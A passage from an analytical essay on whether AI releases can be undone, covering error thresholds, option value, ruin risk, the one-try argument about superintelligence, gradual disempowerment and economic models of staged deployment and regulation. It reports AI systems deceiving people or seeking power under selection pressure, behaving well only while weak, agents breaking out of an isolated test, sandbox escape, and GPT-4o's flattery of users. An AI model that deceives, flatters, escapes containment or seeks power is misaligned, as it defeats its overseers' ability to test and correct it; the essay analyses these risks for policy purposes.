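Finally, a fault has to show before developers build the next system on the faulty one. If a fault takes six months to appear and a developer releases a new model every two months, it will have released three more by the time anyone notices. Until then, selection can act only on what shows early, such as sales and test scores. Natural selection has the same weakness, and does little against diseases that strike after an animal has finished reproducing.

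### How variation can outrun selection

Too much variation destroys what selection has achieved. Bickhard and Campbell illustrate this with a crystal growing in a solution. The crystal grows only at intermediate temperatures, because atoms don't stay where they settle if the solution is too hot and never move into place at absolute zero.

The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a limit of this kind for genes in 1971, now known as the *error threshold*. Suppose that the best genetic sequence in a population has L letters, and that each letter has a chance u of changing when the sequence makes a copy. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, or roughly e^(−uL) when u is small. If the best sequence makes copies σ times as fast as its average rival, it keeps its place only if σe^(−uL) is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives

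L < ln σ / u

Suppose a sequence of 10,000 letters, about the length of many viral genomes, copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, the error rate per letter, u, must stay below 0.00023, or one error in about 4,300 letters. At one error in 10,000 letters, 37% of copies are perfect, so the sequence makes 3.7 perfect copies for every copy that an average rival makes. At one error in 2,000, fewer than 1% are perfect and the figure falls to 0.07. The population then loses its best sequence, even though that sequence still copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals. A hundredfold advantage would only double the maximum error rate.

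Eigen's formula assumes that all the rivals are equally fit and that errors never restore the best sequence, so real populations may lose their adaptations less abruptly. The formula limits the amount of change per copy but not the number of copies per year, so a virus that copies itself accurately can reproduce at any speed without crossing the threshold. Applied to AI, the threshold is therefore an argument against changing too much between rounds of checks, and only indirectly for deploying slowly.

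Similar arithmetic applies to corrections. Suppose a developer has corrected 200 faults in a model, and each correction has a 1% chance of failing to carry over to the next version. The chance that all 200 survive is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Unlike nature, the developer can test for every old fault before releasing the new version. But this protects only the corrections that somebody wrote a test for, and testers need time to run the tests.

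### Costs that the comparison hides

In nature, a bad mutation harms the organism that carries it, and that organism's line may die out. By the usual estimate, more than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so evolution's successes came with enormous losses. With AI, the developer makes the trial, but much of the harm may fall on users, or on people who never chose to use the system. AEI quotes Wildavsky's denial that the rule of sacrifice requires particular individuals to give up their lives or limbs. But if the parts of a society face real risks, some individuals will get hurt, and it matters whether they agreed to take part and whether anyone compensates them. Wildavsky criticised the American tort system, under which injured people can sue for damages. This surprised Katzman, because the system spreads the losses from accidents and may make people readier to accept new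 technology.

People who look back on a history of risk-taking also see mainly the survivors. Suppose a thousand companies each release ten untested products, and each product has a 5% chance of ruining its company. About 600 companies will survive. Each can truthfully report ten releases and no disasters, and might conclude that testing is a waste of money. The same bias weakens any claim that humanity will survive the next technology because it has survived all the others, just as it weakened Taleb's appeal to life's unbroken record. It doesn't undermine the evidence on American death rates, because those count the dead.

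Another objection is that selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not people value it. A cold virus that makes people cough spreads better than one that doesn't, though the coughing may not help the patient. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied this to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He thinks natural selection will act on AI systems because they vary, developers copy features of successful systems into later ones, and some systems spread more than others. He argues that competing companies and armies will adopt the systems that give them an advantage and supervise them less and less. He expects this to favour selfish systems, including ones that deceive people or gain power when it serves their goals.

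His argument shows the direction of selection pressure but not its strength. People choose which AI systems to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and they could choose the safe ones. But breeders who liked flat faces produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, because the visible trait they selected for also harmed breathing. Buyers of AI can see whether a system is quick, cheap and pleasant to use, but not easily whether it would deceive them in a situation they have never met. Faster selection by buyers therefore won't remove a tendency to deceive and may spread it. Laws that make companies pay for harm can change which traits are selected, provided someone can trace the harm to its source.

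### Letting theories fail in people's place

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science whose ideas Simonton finds strikingly close to Campbell's, accepted that knowledge grows by trial and error but drew a different lesson from it. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he compared an amoeba with Einstein. Both try things and make mistakes, but the amoeba may die of its mistake, while Einstein could write his theory down, look for errors in it, and discard it without dying himself.

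Engineers routinely use trial and error in simulation. Psych Web describes a search for better jet engines in which a program varied four design features, including the compressor's pressure ratio, and kept the versions with the best thrust and efficiency. The search followed Campbell's scheme exactly, but the bad engines failed only in simulation, so they put no passengers at risk.

AI developers can do much the same with simulated customers, staff whose job is to attack the model, and copies of the model on isolated computers. Trial and error can be very fast in these settings. But the isolation has to hold, and OpenAI's agents broke out of such a test in July 2026. The tests must also resemble real use, or faults will appear only when the system reaches people, as happened with the OpenAI model whose problems the company's own staff discovered. A trial with a few dozen informed volunteers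 can catch some of these faults before a hundred million people encounter them.

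## Can a mistake be undone?

Trial and error is safe only if people can undo a failed trial, so a developer should first ask whether anyone could undo a release, and then how useful it would be.

Being able to stop an AI system doesn't mean we can repair the damage it has done. Withdrawing a chatbot an hour after it starts giving bad medical advice protects people who would have asked it later, but doesn't help a patient who has already followed the advice.

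### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. Building in a wild valley destroys it permanently, but a developer who leaves it alone can still build later. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (not the Ronald Fisher of the geometric model), and separately Claude Henry, showed that the usual comparison of average costs and benefits favours building too soon because it leaves out *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

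Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 10 in each of two periods, and a 10% chance of being harmful and causing a loss of 60 in each. Its average value in one period is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. The table shows what different choices are worth if the developer makes the best decision it can in the second period, given what it knows by then.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
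|---|---|---|---|
| Release permanently now | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait, and time reveals the truth | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and time reveals nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Release now, and withdraw the system if use shows it is harmful | 3 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 12 |
| Run a permanent trial at 5% scale that reveals the truth | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 9 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 60 = 8.7 | 8.85 |

An analyst who forgets that people may learn something by waiting values waiting at 3 and immediate release at 6, and so releases the system at once. If time will reveal the truth, waiting is worth 9 and releasing was a mistake. The option value is the difference between the two estimates of waiting, 9 − 3 = 6. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes it as the value of information to someone who has not yet committed. After a permanent release, the same information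 is worth nothing because there is no decision left to change. None of this depends on disliking risk, so it applies even to a developer who cares only about the average result.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even though option value is never negative. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) corrected another economist who had confused these two points. In the example, waiting is worthwhile because it gives up 3 in the first period and avoids an average loss of 0.1 × 60 = 6 in the second. If the chance of harm were only 5%, waiting would give up 6.5 to avoid a loss of 3. Releasing at once would be worth 13 and waiting 9.5, even though the release is permanent. The two choices are equally good when the chance of harm is about 7.7%. If the system would stay in use for ten periods instead of two, that figure falls to about 1.6%, because a permanent mistake would do harm for much longer.

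The best result in the table, 12, comes from a release the developer can withdraw, because users benefit during the first period and the developer learns from it. But this assumes the developer is certain to notice any harm. If the chance of noticing is only 50%, the release is worth 9, the same as waiting for the truth to emerge over time. If there is no chance, the option to withdraw adds nothing, and the release is worth 6, the same as a permanent one.

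When only use can reveal the truth, waiting is worth 3, and even a permanent trial is much better, worth 9 − 3s at a fraction s of full scale. The developer should therefore choose the smallest trial large enough to reveal the truth. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil companies, which may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. They thought such cases were less common than people assume, because research usually reveals more about environmental damage than development does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies the argument to technology that can only scale up, where holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later.

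### Repeated risks of ruin

These calculations treat harm as an amount that later gains can outweigh, so they don't work for a loss that prevents any later gains, like that of a gambler who loses everything and has nothing left to bet. Taleb and his co-authors call this ruin in *The Precautionary Principle*, and point out that repeated small risks of it add up.

If an action has a probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving it is 1 − p. The chance of surviving n such actions, if they are independent, is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin at some point is

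1 − (1 − p)^n

Taking a 1% risk of ruin 100 times gives a 63% chance of ruin (1 − 0.99^100). Each decision could look reasonable at the time, especially as the previous ones had all turned out well. If the risk is one in ten thousand per action, the chance of ruin is 1% after 100 actions but passes 50% after about 7,000.

Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This is true only if the risk does not shrink quickly enough. Suppose the first release of an AI system carries a 1% risk of ruin, and developers learn enough to halve the risk with each release after that. The total risk then stays below 2% however many systems they release. But each new system is more capable than the last, and the risk could rise if capability grows faster than developers' knowledge of how to control the systems.

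They also treat ruin as infinitely bad, so that even a tiny probability of it outweighs every benefit. But delay may carry a tiny probability of ruin too, for instance from a pandemic that a better AI system would have helped to stop. If the expected harm is infinite either way, the rule gives no reason to prefer one choice over the other. It is more useful to treat ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely so, and then ask which choice makes it less likely.

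### Disasters with no second attempt

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically. He points out that people learned to manage epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by living through them. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster in this way, so trial and error cannot work. People would have to foresee the disaster and pay to prevent it.

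This is a stronger version of Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm. It rules out learning from the disaster itself, but people may still learn from smaller failures with the same cause. How much they can learn depends on how closely the small failures resemble the large one.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back because people can't un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists could not have known this beforehand. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, any one of millions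 of people could have destroyed a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely by default, meaning unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He says that whether the hypothesis is true is an open question.

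One kind of black ball would do its damage by accident on first use. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American scientists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954 they calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. A staged release does not protect against this kind of danger, because the first stage would be enough to cause the disaster.

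The urn image is misleading in one respect, because a ball's colour is fixed before anyone draws it, whereas how dangerous a technology is depends on what else exists at the time. Bostrom allows for this when he says that protective technology can close a vulnerability. For example, an AI system that finds security flaws is much more dangerous before defenders have used it to repair their software than afterwards. So even when nobody can undo a discovery, it may matter a great deal who uses it first.

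### Whether there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get only one try at building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, gives the core of the argument. Developers can test an AI safely only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but they need it to behave well once it is strong enough to do so. A weaker AI may behave well only because it has no realistic alternative, so its record is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

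They compare AI to a co-worker, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power, but this would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because he would know the townspeople could still overpower him.

Testers might try to trick an AI into believing that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI they worry about is more capable than one that testers can fool, and that being told about a weapon differs from having built one and understanding how it works. To predict the real case from the test, the testers need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable. The first real test of that theory would come when a mistake is fatal.

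A mistake can disable the tools that developers built to correct it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers could not reach it to make repairs, so they had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and they never regained contact. AI developers risk something similar if they rely on AI systems to monitor, test or repair other AI systems, since one fault could then damage both the system and the means of fixing it.

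Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. Christiano separates the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try from the claim that they can learn nothing from failures before it. He expects them to learn a lot from experiments and from trial and error on earlier systems. *Irretrievability* agrees that practice helps. What NASA had learned from earlier spacecraft probably helped Mars Observer, launched in 1992, get further, but NASA still lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit.

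The disagreement is about how different the critical system will be from the last one that developers could safely test. A commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* accepts the comparison with rockets and asks how hard it would be to fly a rocket with twice the thrust of any tested before, on the first attempt. If that is the right comparison, earlier systems give highly relevant practice. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures that people can study and a failure that kills them. Even with small steps, developers eventually reach a system that could fail in the second way. Small steps do help by making the last safe test more like the critical case, but developers may not know which test is the last safe one.

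One can also deny that any single AI must become powerful enough for its failure to be fatal. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no AI system could take over alone. Several systems would then have to attempt a takeover together. This is a good aim, but it is less reassuring if most of those systems are copies of one model, because a shared fault could make them all seek power at about the same time without any agreement.

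According to a review in Lawfare, the book's central thesis is unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. That seems fair. The one-try argument gives a reason to discount a good safety record when a new system will have opportunities that earlier ones lacked, but it does not show that disaster is likely. The argument also applies to building and running such a system at all, so slowing its public release would not be enough.

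### Which AI releases can people take back?

For systems without that kind of power, whether a mistake can be undone depends mainly on who holds the model. The developer of a *hosted model* runs it on computers it controls, and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can withdraw the model or restore an older version for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI began to reverse an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company could not take back what the model had already told people. Software that a faulty model wrote also keeps running after the model is withdrawn, and a criminal can keep any instructions it gave.

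*Published weights* are much harder to take back. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, copies spread to computers it doesn't control. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch, and people who want to misuse the old version can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

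Publishing weights is therefore a permanent release, worth 6 in the example if the developer does it immediately. A developer that hosts the model for the first period and publishes it in the second only if it proves safe gets 3 + 9 = 12. This works less well in practice because hosting does not reveal every danger. Some appear only after outsiders have retrained the model, which the developer can prevent only while it keeps the weights private.

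A permanent release doesn't necessarily cause permanent harm. If equally capable models are already public, one more may add little danger, and the danger may fall as defences improve. Permanence also has benefits. Researchers can keep studying a published model, and businesses that depend on it can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes.

When someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses control of the model without having chosen to. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them where anyone could download them. A more careful thief would keep the theft secret, so nobody would know to prepare for misuse. Holding back a model keeps a company's choices open only if it can protect the weights, and the longer it stores a model worth stealing, the more time thieves have to try.

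Finally, an institution may come to depend on a system that it could technically switch off tomorrow. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Those users had lost something they liked, but a hospital that had dismissed the staff who used to do the model's work would be far worse off. The developer might then not dare to withdraw even a model it knew was faulty.

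### How reversible steps become irreversible

A hypothetical hospital has 20 specialists who read medical scans, and each can train one newcomer every five years. The hospital adopts an AI system and lets two specialists go each year. After the first year, the remaining 18 could easily train two replacements within five years. After nine years, only two specialists are left, and they would need 20 years to bring the number back to 20, even if it doubled every five years. After ten years, nobody is left to train newcomers, so the hospital can no longer reverse any of the cuts, including the early ones that were once easy to reverse.

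The hospital could still hire specialists from elsewhere, unless other hospitals had done the same. Bostrom describes this type of danger in his 2019 paper, where many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful and the combined effect is devastating. In his 2002 paper, he uses the term "whimpers" for existential disasters in which a civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what people value.

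Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could bring about such a loss without any system seizing power. Economies and governments have served people partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which lets people demand something in return. As AI takes over this work, companies and states have less reason to meet those demands. Losses in one area then make losses in another more likely. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it, and a government that gets its revenue from such companies can ignore the voters who object. Any one company could go back to employing people, but it would lose business to rivals that didn't.

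Slow change can give people time to notice and respond. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although industry had used them for decades. But those governments did not depend on the chemicals to govern. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people's power to respond shrinks as the change proceeds.

If AI systems do what their users want, people could also ask them for warnings and for help in protecting their interests. This would help more when people are unaware of a danger than when everyone sees it but anyone who held back alone would lose out to the others. Even then, AI systems might make it easier to negotiate and enforce an agreement to hold back together.

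A third reason for doubt is that people can keep power without doing useful work. Pensioners, for example, keep their property and their votes. But they live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, which would not be true in a society where hardly anyone worked. States funded by oil revenue may be a closer comparison, since they need little tax from their citizens. Many of them give citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of the bargaining power that helped to create them, at least for some decades.

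Nobody has measured how close any society is to the point where it could not turn back, and Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument about incentives more than a forecast. An individual institution can much more easily find out whether it could turn back. A hospital can switch off its AI system for one supervised day each month and see whether its staff can still do the work. If they do worse each time, the hospital should rebuild their skills before giving the AI more of their work.

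## What can be learned by use, and what by waiting

Keeping a choice open is useful only if people learn something before they have to choose. People can learn some facts about an AI system only by using it, which economists call learning by doing. They can learn others over time even if use doesn't grow, as researchers run experiments and outsiders study existing systems. Waiting also gives people time to protect themselves, for instance by repairing software that a new model could attack. Developers who say they must release a system to learn are claiming that waiting would teach them much less, and outsiders can check that claim.

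### OpenAI's case for learning by use

The best argument for early release is that millions of users can expose failures that testers didn't think to look for. OpenAI argued in 2023 for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It expected society to face large questions about bias, lost jobs and what AI systems should be allowed to do, and thought the right answers would depend on the path the technology took. It also said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Early release would also give people time to adapt while the systems were still fairly weak.

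In 2025 OpenAI also argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" if AI advances gradually. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, to arrive in a sudden jump. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for the jump, by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expected a "continuous world", in which AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

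OpenAI called insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said it might limit the model to trusted users, or keep it private and release tools the model had developed.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is a good test of the argument. OpenAI first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good, so it released the update to everyone. Within days, users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas. Wide use did expose the fault, but the small trial could have exposed it too if OpenAI had measured flattery.

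### Objections to OpenAI's case

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported several objections to the 2025 statement. Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, denied that OpenAI's caution in 2019 had come from expecting a sudden jump. The company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which he considered fully consistent with iterative deployment. He was more worried that if OpenAI treats its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, people who raise concerns may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company will stop releasing models.

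GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but Brundage seems right that this doesn't make the caution a mistake, just as arriving safely doesn't make it a mistake to have worn a seat belt. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi points out that nobody knew in 2019 what GPT-2 would do in public, and that OpenAI found out while it could still switch the model off.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a lot from earlier ones, and he was not convinced by its argument that they wouldn't. thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 may each have been a large jump. He fears that a future model's greater abilities could defeat existing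 safety methods and, at the same time, make failure much more dangerous. Developers would then get the least help from their experience with the previous model at the time they most needed it.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from AI, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do it. That claim goes too far, since social media companies routinely test changes on users who never agreed to take part. Developers also cannot fix a fault before someone finds it. His objection is strongest when a developer could have foreseen the harm or found it by testing with a few willing volunteers.

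### Collingridge's dilemma

People learn about a technology by using it, but they also come to depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the larger problems became obvious, people had already arranged their towns around driving.

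In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans warns of something similar in AI. By the time a harm appears, developers may have developed one kind of system so far that they can't switch to a safer kind. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. He proposes funding research on other designs so that people have something to switch to.

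Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem. The dilemma is also less severe if limited use teaches people enough while change is still easy. Economists disagree about when that is likely, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

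### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a danger simply by waiting. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that students were doing worse.

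Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Meanwhile, the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, which improves by 2% a year. Sectors therefore switch in order of danger, starting with the least dangerous. The table applies the paper's formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

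| | Grows by 2.6% a year | Grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | year 18 | year 9 |
| Half have switched | year 35 | year 48 |
| All have switched | year 43 | year 59 |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts sooner, because it soon produces much more than the old one. But dangerous sectors should wait longer to adopt it, because its damage also grows faster. The example discounts the future at 4% a year, so permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage (1 divided by 0.014, the gap between the two rates). If the damage grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 times the first year's damage. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the faster technology's total value, because most of its benefits lie far in the future. A one-year delay loses roughly 0.2% of that value, compared with 1.4% for the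 slower technology.

This result does not hold if the discount rate is 5% instead of 4%. Under the same formula, all sectors then switch by about year 36 with the slower technology and year 32 with the faster one, so faster growth no longer delays full adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that the effect reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, and they caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they simply assumed the one half, so 40 and 60 years should not be read as forecasts.

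Their point about private firms depends less on these numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will switch too early, and firms may also switch in the wrong order. Disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt a technology they should adopt last. A rule that makes the most dangerous sectors wait can change the order, whereas a tax at the same rate for every sector can only slow everyone down.

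### How many people a test needs

In the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from May 2026, a developer can first try a system on a limited number of people. The chance that the trial produces useful information rises with the number of people in it, but more and more slowly. With m people, the chance is

(m/κ)^α

where κ is the number that makes success certain and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is one half, a trial with 100 people has a 10% chance of success, and one with 2,500 people has a 50% chance.

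If the system is probably beneficial on balance, everyone should get it at once. Otherwise, each extra person in the trial adds some expected harm now and some chance of a better decision later. The best number of people, up to a maximum of κ, is

m = κ (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

where N is the population and Λ is the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the net harm of adding one person to the trial. Suppose that N is a million and Λ is 0.01. The best trial then has 2,500 people. A developer that counts only half of the net harm puts Λ at 0.02 and runs the trial on 10,000 people. In this model the developer's own interests lead it to run trials, but the trials are too large.

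A regulator could try to correct this by charging the developer for any harm it causes. That works if the developer and the regulator agree about the danger. But suppose the regulator expects $50 million of harm and an optimistic developer expects $5 million. If the developer stands to earn $20 million, it will go ahead, because it expects a bill of only $5 million. The regulator could instead charge in advance and adjust the charge for the developer's optimism, but the developer would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A company also can't pay in full for damage that exceeds its assets.

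Guerreiro and colleagues recommend requiring a trial with a maximum size, after which the regulator either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, but it must be able to withdraw the system, because in their model a trial is worthless if the first release is permanent.

They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said of the risks of AI that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". In their model, developers may indeed have to ship something, but shipping to 2,500 people could be enough. They report that people used to find it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

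However, nobody knows κ or α for a real AI system. Both surely differ from one fault to another, and a trial large enough to reveal rude answers may be far too small to reveal a rare kind of dangerous advice.

### If only use reveals the danger

Gans assumes that nobody can detect a harm until people use the technology, and that the chance of detecting it equals current use as a share of full-scale use. If half of the possible users have the technology, there is a 50% chance of detecting a real harm.

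Suppose that full use brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, that it also causes damage of 40 in each period if the technology is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. With no chance to learn, a regulator should allow the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the probability is 35%, but people can stop using the technology after the first period. Full use in the first period causes an expected loss of 0.35 × 40 − 10 = 4, but it also shows whether the technology is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is safe and people can keep using it, which adds an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.65 × 10 = 5.85. The regulator should therefore allow full use at once, despite the expected loss in the first period. The same is true for any probability of harm up to about 39%.

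If people can't stop using the technology, being able to learn about its harms makes an optimistic regulator slow down and a pessimistic one speed up. At a 20% probability of harm, a regulator who can't learn would allow full use, but one who can should start with about 69%, so that the rest of the economy is safe if harm appears. At 28%, a regulator who can't learn would allow no use, but one who can should allow about 42%, because they can expand use later if no harm appears.

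Gans also compares these results with the case where laboratories can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology. The next table shows how each kind of learning affects the best pace in the first period.

| | People can stop using it | People can't stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster or unchanged for pessimists |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

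The case for speed depends heavily on the assumption that information grows in proportion to use. If a trial at 1% of full scale revealed just as much, the regulator in the example would give up 0.04 instead of 4 to get the information, and would have no reason to allow full use at first. So a developer can't simply cite the model to support a wide release. In his newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself favoured more small-scale experiments over a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

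Some effects appear only with wide use, because they come from people responding to each other. Gans points out that laboratory tests suit medicines and buildings, which behave much the same in a test as in ordinary life. But a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. In schools, generative AI makes it harder to assess students and could demotivate them, though in the longer term it could also tutor them individually. A trial that gives a chatbot to one student in a hundred won't show how teachers change their exams. A developer could learn more by giving it to every student in one district, which would still leave most schools unaffected.

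### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. They describe a technology by its level, meaning the scale at which a firm has developed or deployed it, and by how much time has passed. Information can grow with either. More use and more time don't always substitute for each other, because a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a system for long enough. For example, a harm that appears after a hundred million people have used a system for a year may not appear when a thousand people use it for a year or when a hundred million use it for a day.

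They also assume that the level can rise or stay the same but never fall, so keeping it low has an option value, though this delays any benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, either because other people bear much of the harm or because the firm gains more from success than society does.

The regulator first works out what it would do if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The resulting plan depends on the evidence. For example, it might allow a million users in January and ten million in April if there has been no serious trouble, but stay at a million if there has. The level the plan allows at each date becomes a legal maximum. The firm pays no tax or penalty at levels below this maximum and can never exceed it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an *adaptive speed limit* because it caps how far the firm can raise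 the level in each period, and the cap depends on what people learn.

The firm is also free to go more slowly. Suppose the April limit is ten million users and the firm stops at two million because it has received complaints that the regulator hasn't seen. The firm cares less about harm than society does, so if the firm prefers to wait, society has at least as much reason to prefer it. The regulator benefits from the firm's private knowledge without having to learn it. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing extra, and society still does as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, within the model's assumptions, no other rule, including any system of taxes, has a better worst case across everything the firm might know or want.

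They also ask whether the regulator would keep to its own rule. Suppose it charged a fee for each expansion below the limit. If the fee were later about to prevent an expansion the regulator wanted, the regulator would be tempted to waive it. A firm that expected this could hold back until the regulator gave in. When the number of possible levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst case and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon.

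Waiting can provide information, and it can also give people time to develop laws, vaccines or better safety methods that might make a dangerous technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same kind of limit works in this case too, provided that the regulator's plan takes this possibility into account.

The argument holds only if the firm has no reasons of its own to be more cautious than society. A developer might keep a useful model from the public to use it privately, and an upper limit would not prevent that. The guarantee also protects society only from the firm's private beliefs. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, it will set the limit too high, and a risk-loving firm may go right up to it.

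### What the models leave open

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how anyone could monitor and enforce them. They also don't say what the level should measure. For AI, it could be the number of users, the computing power used in training, or how much a system may do without asking a person. A firm could hold one of these steady while raising another.

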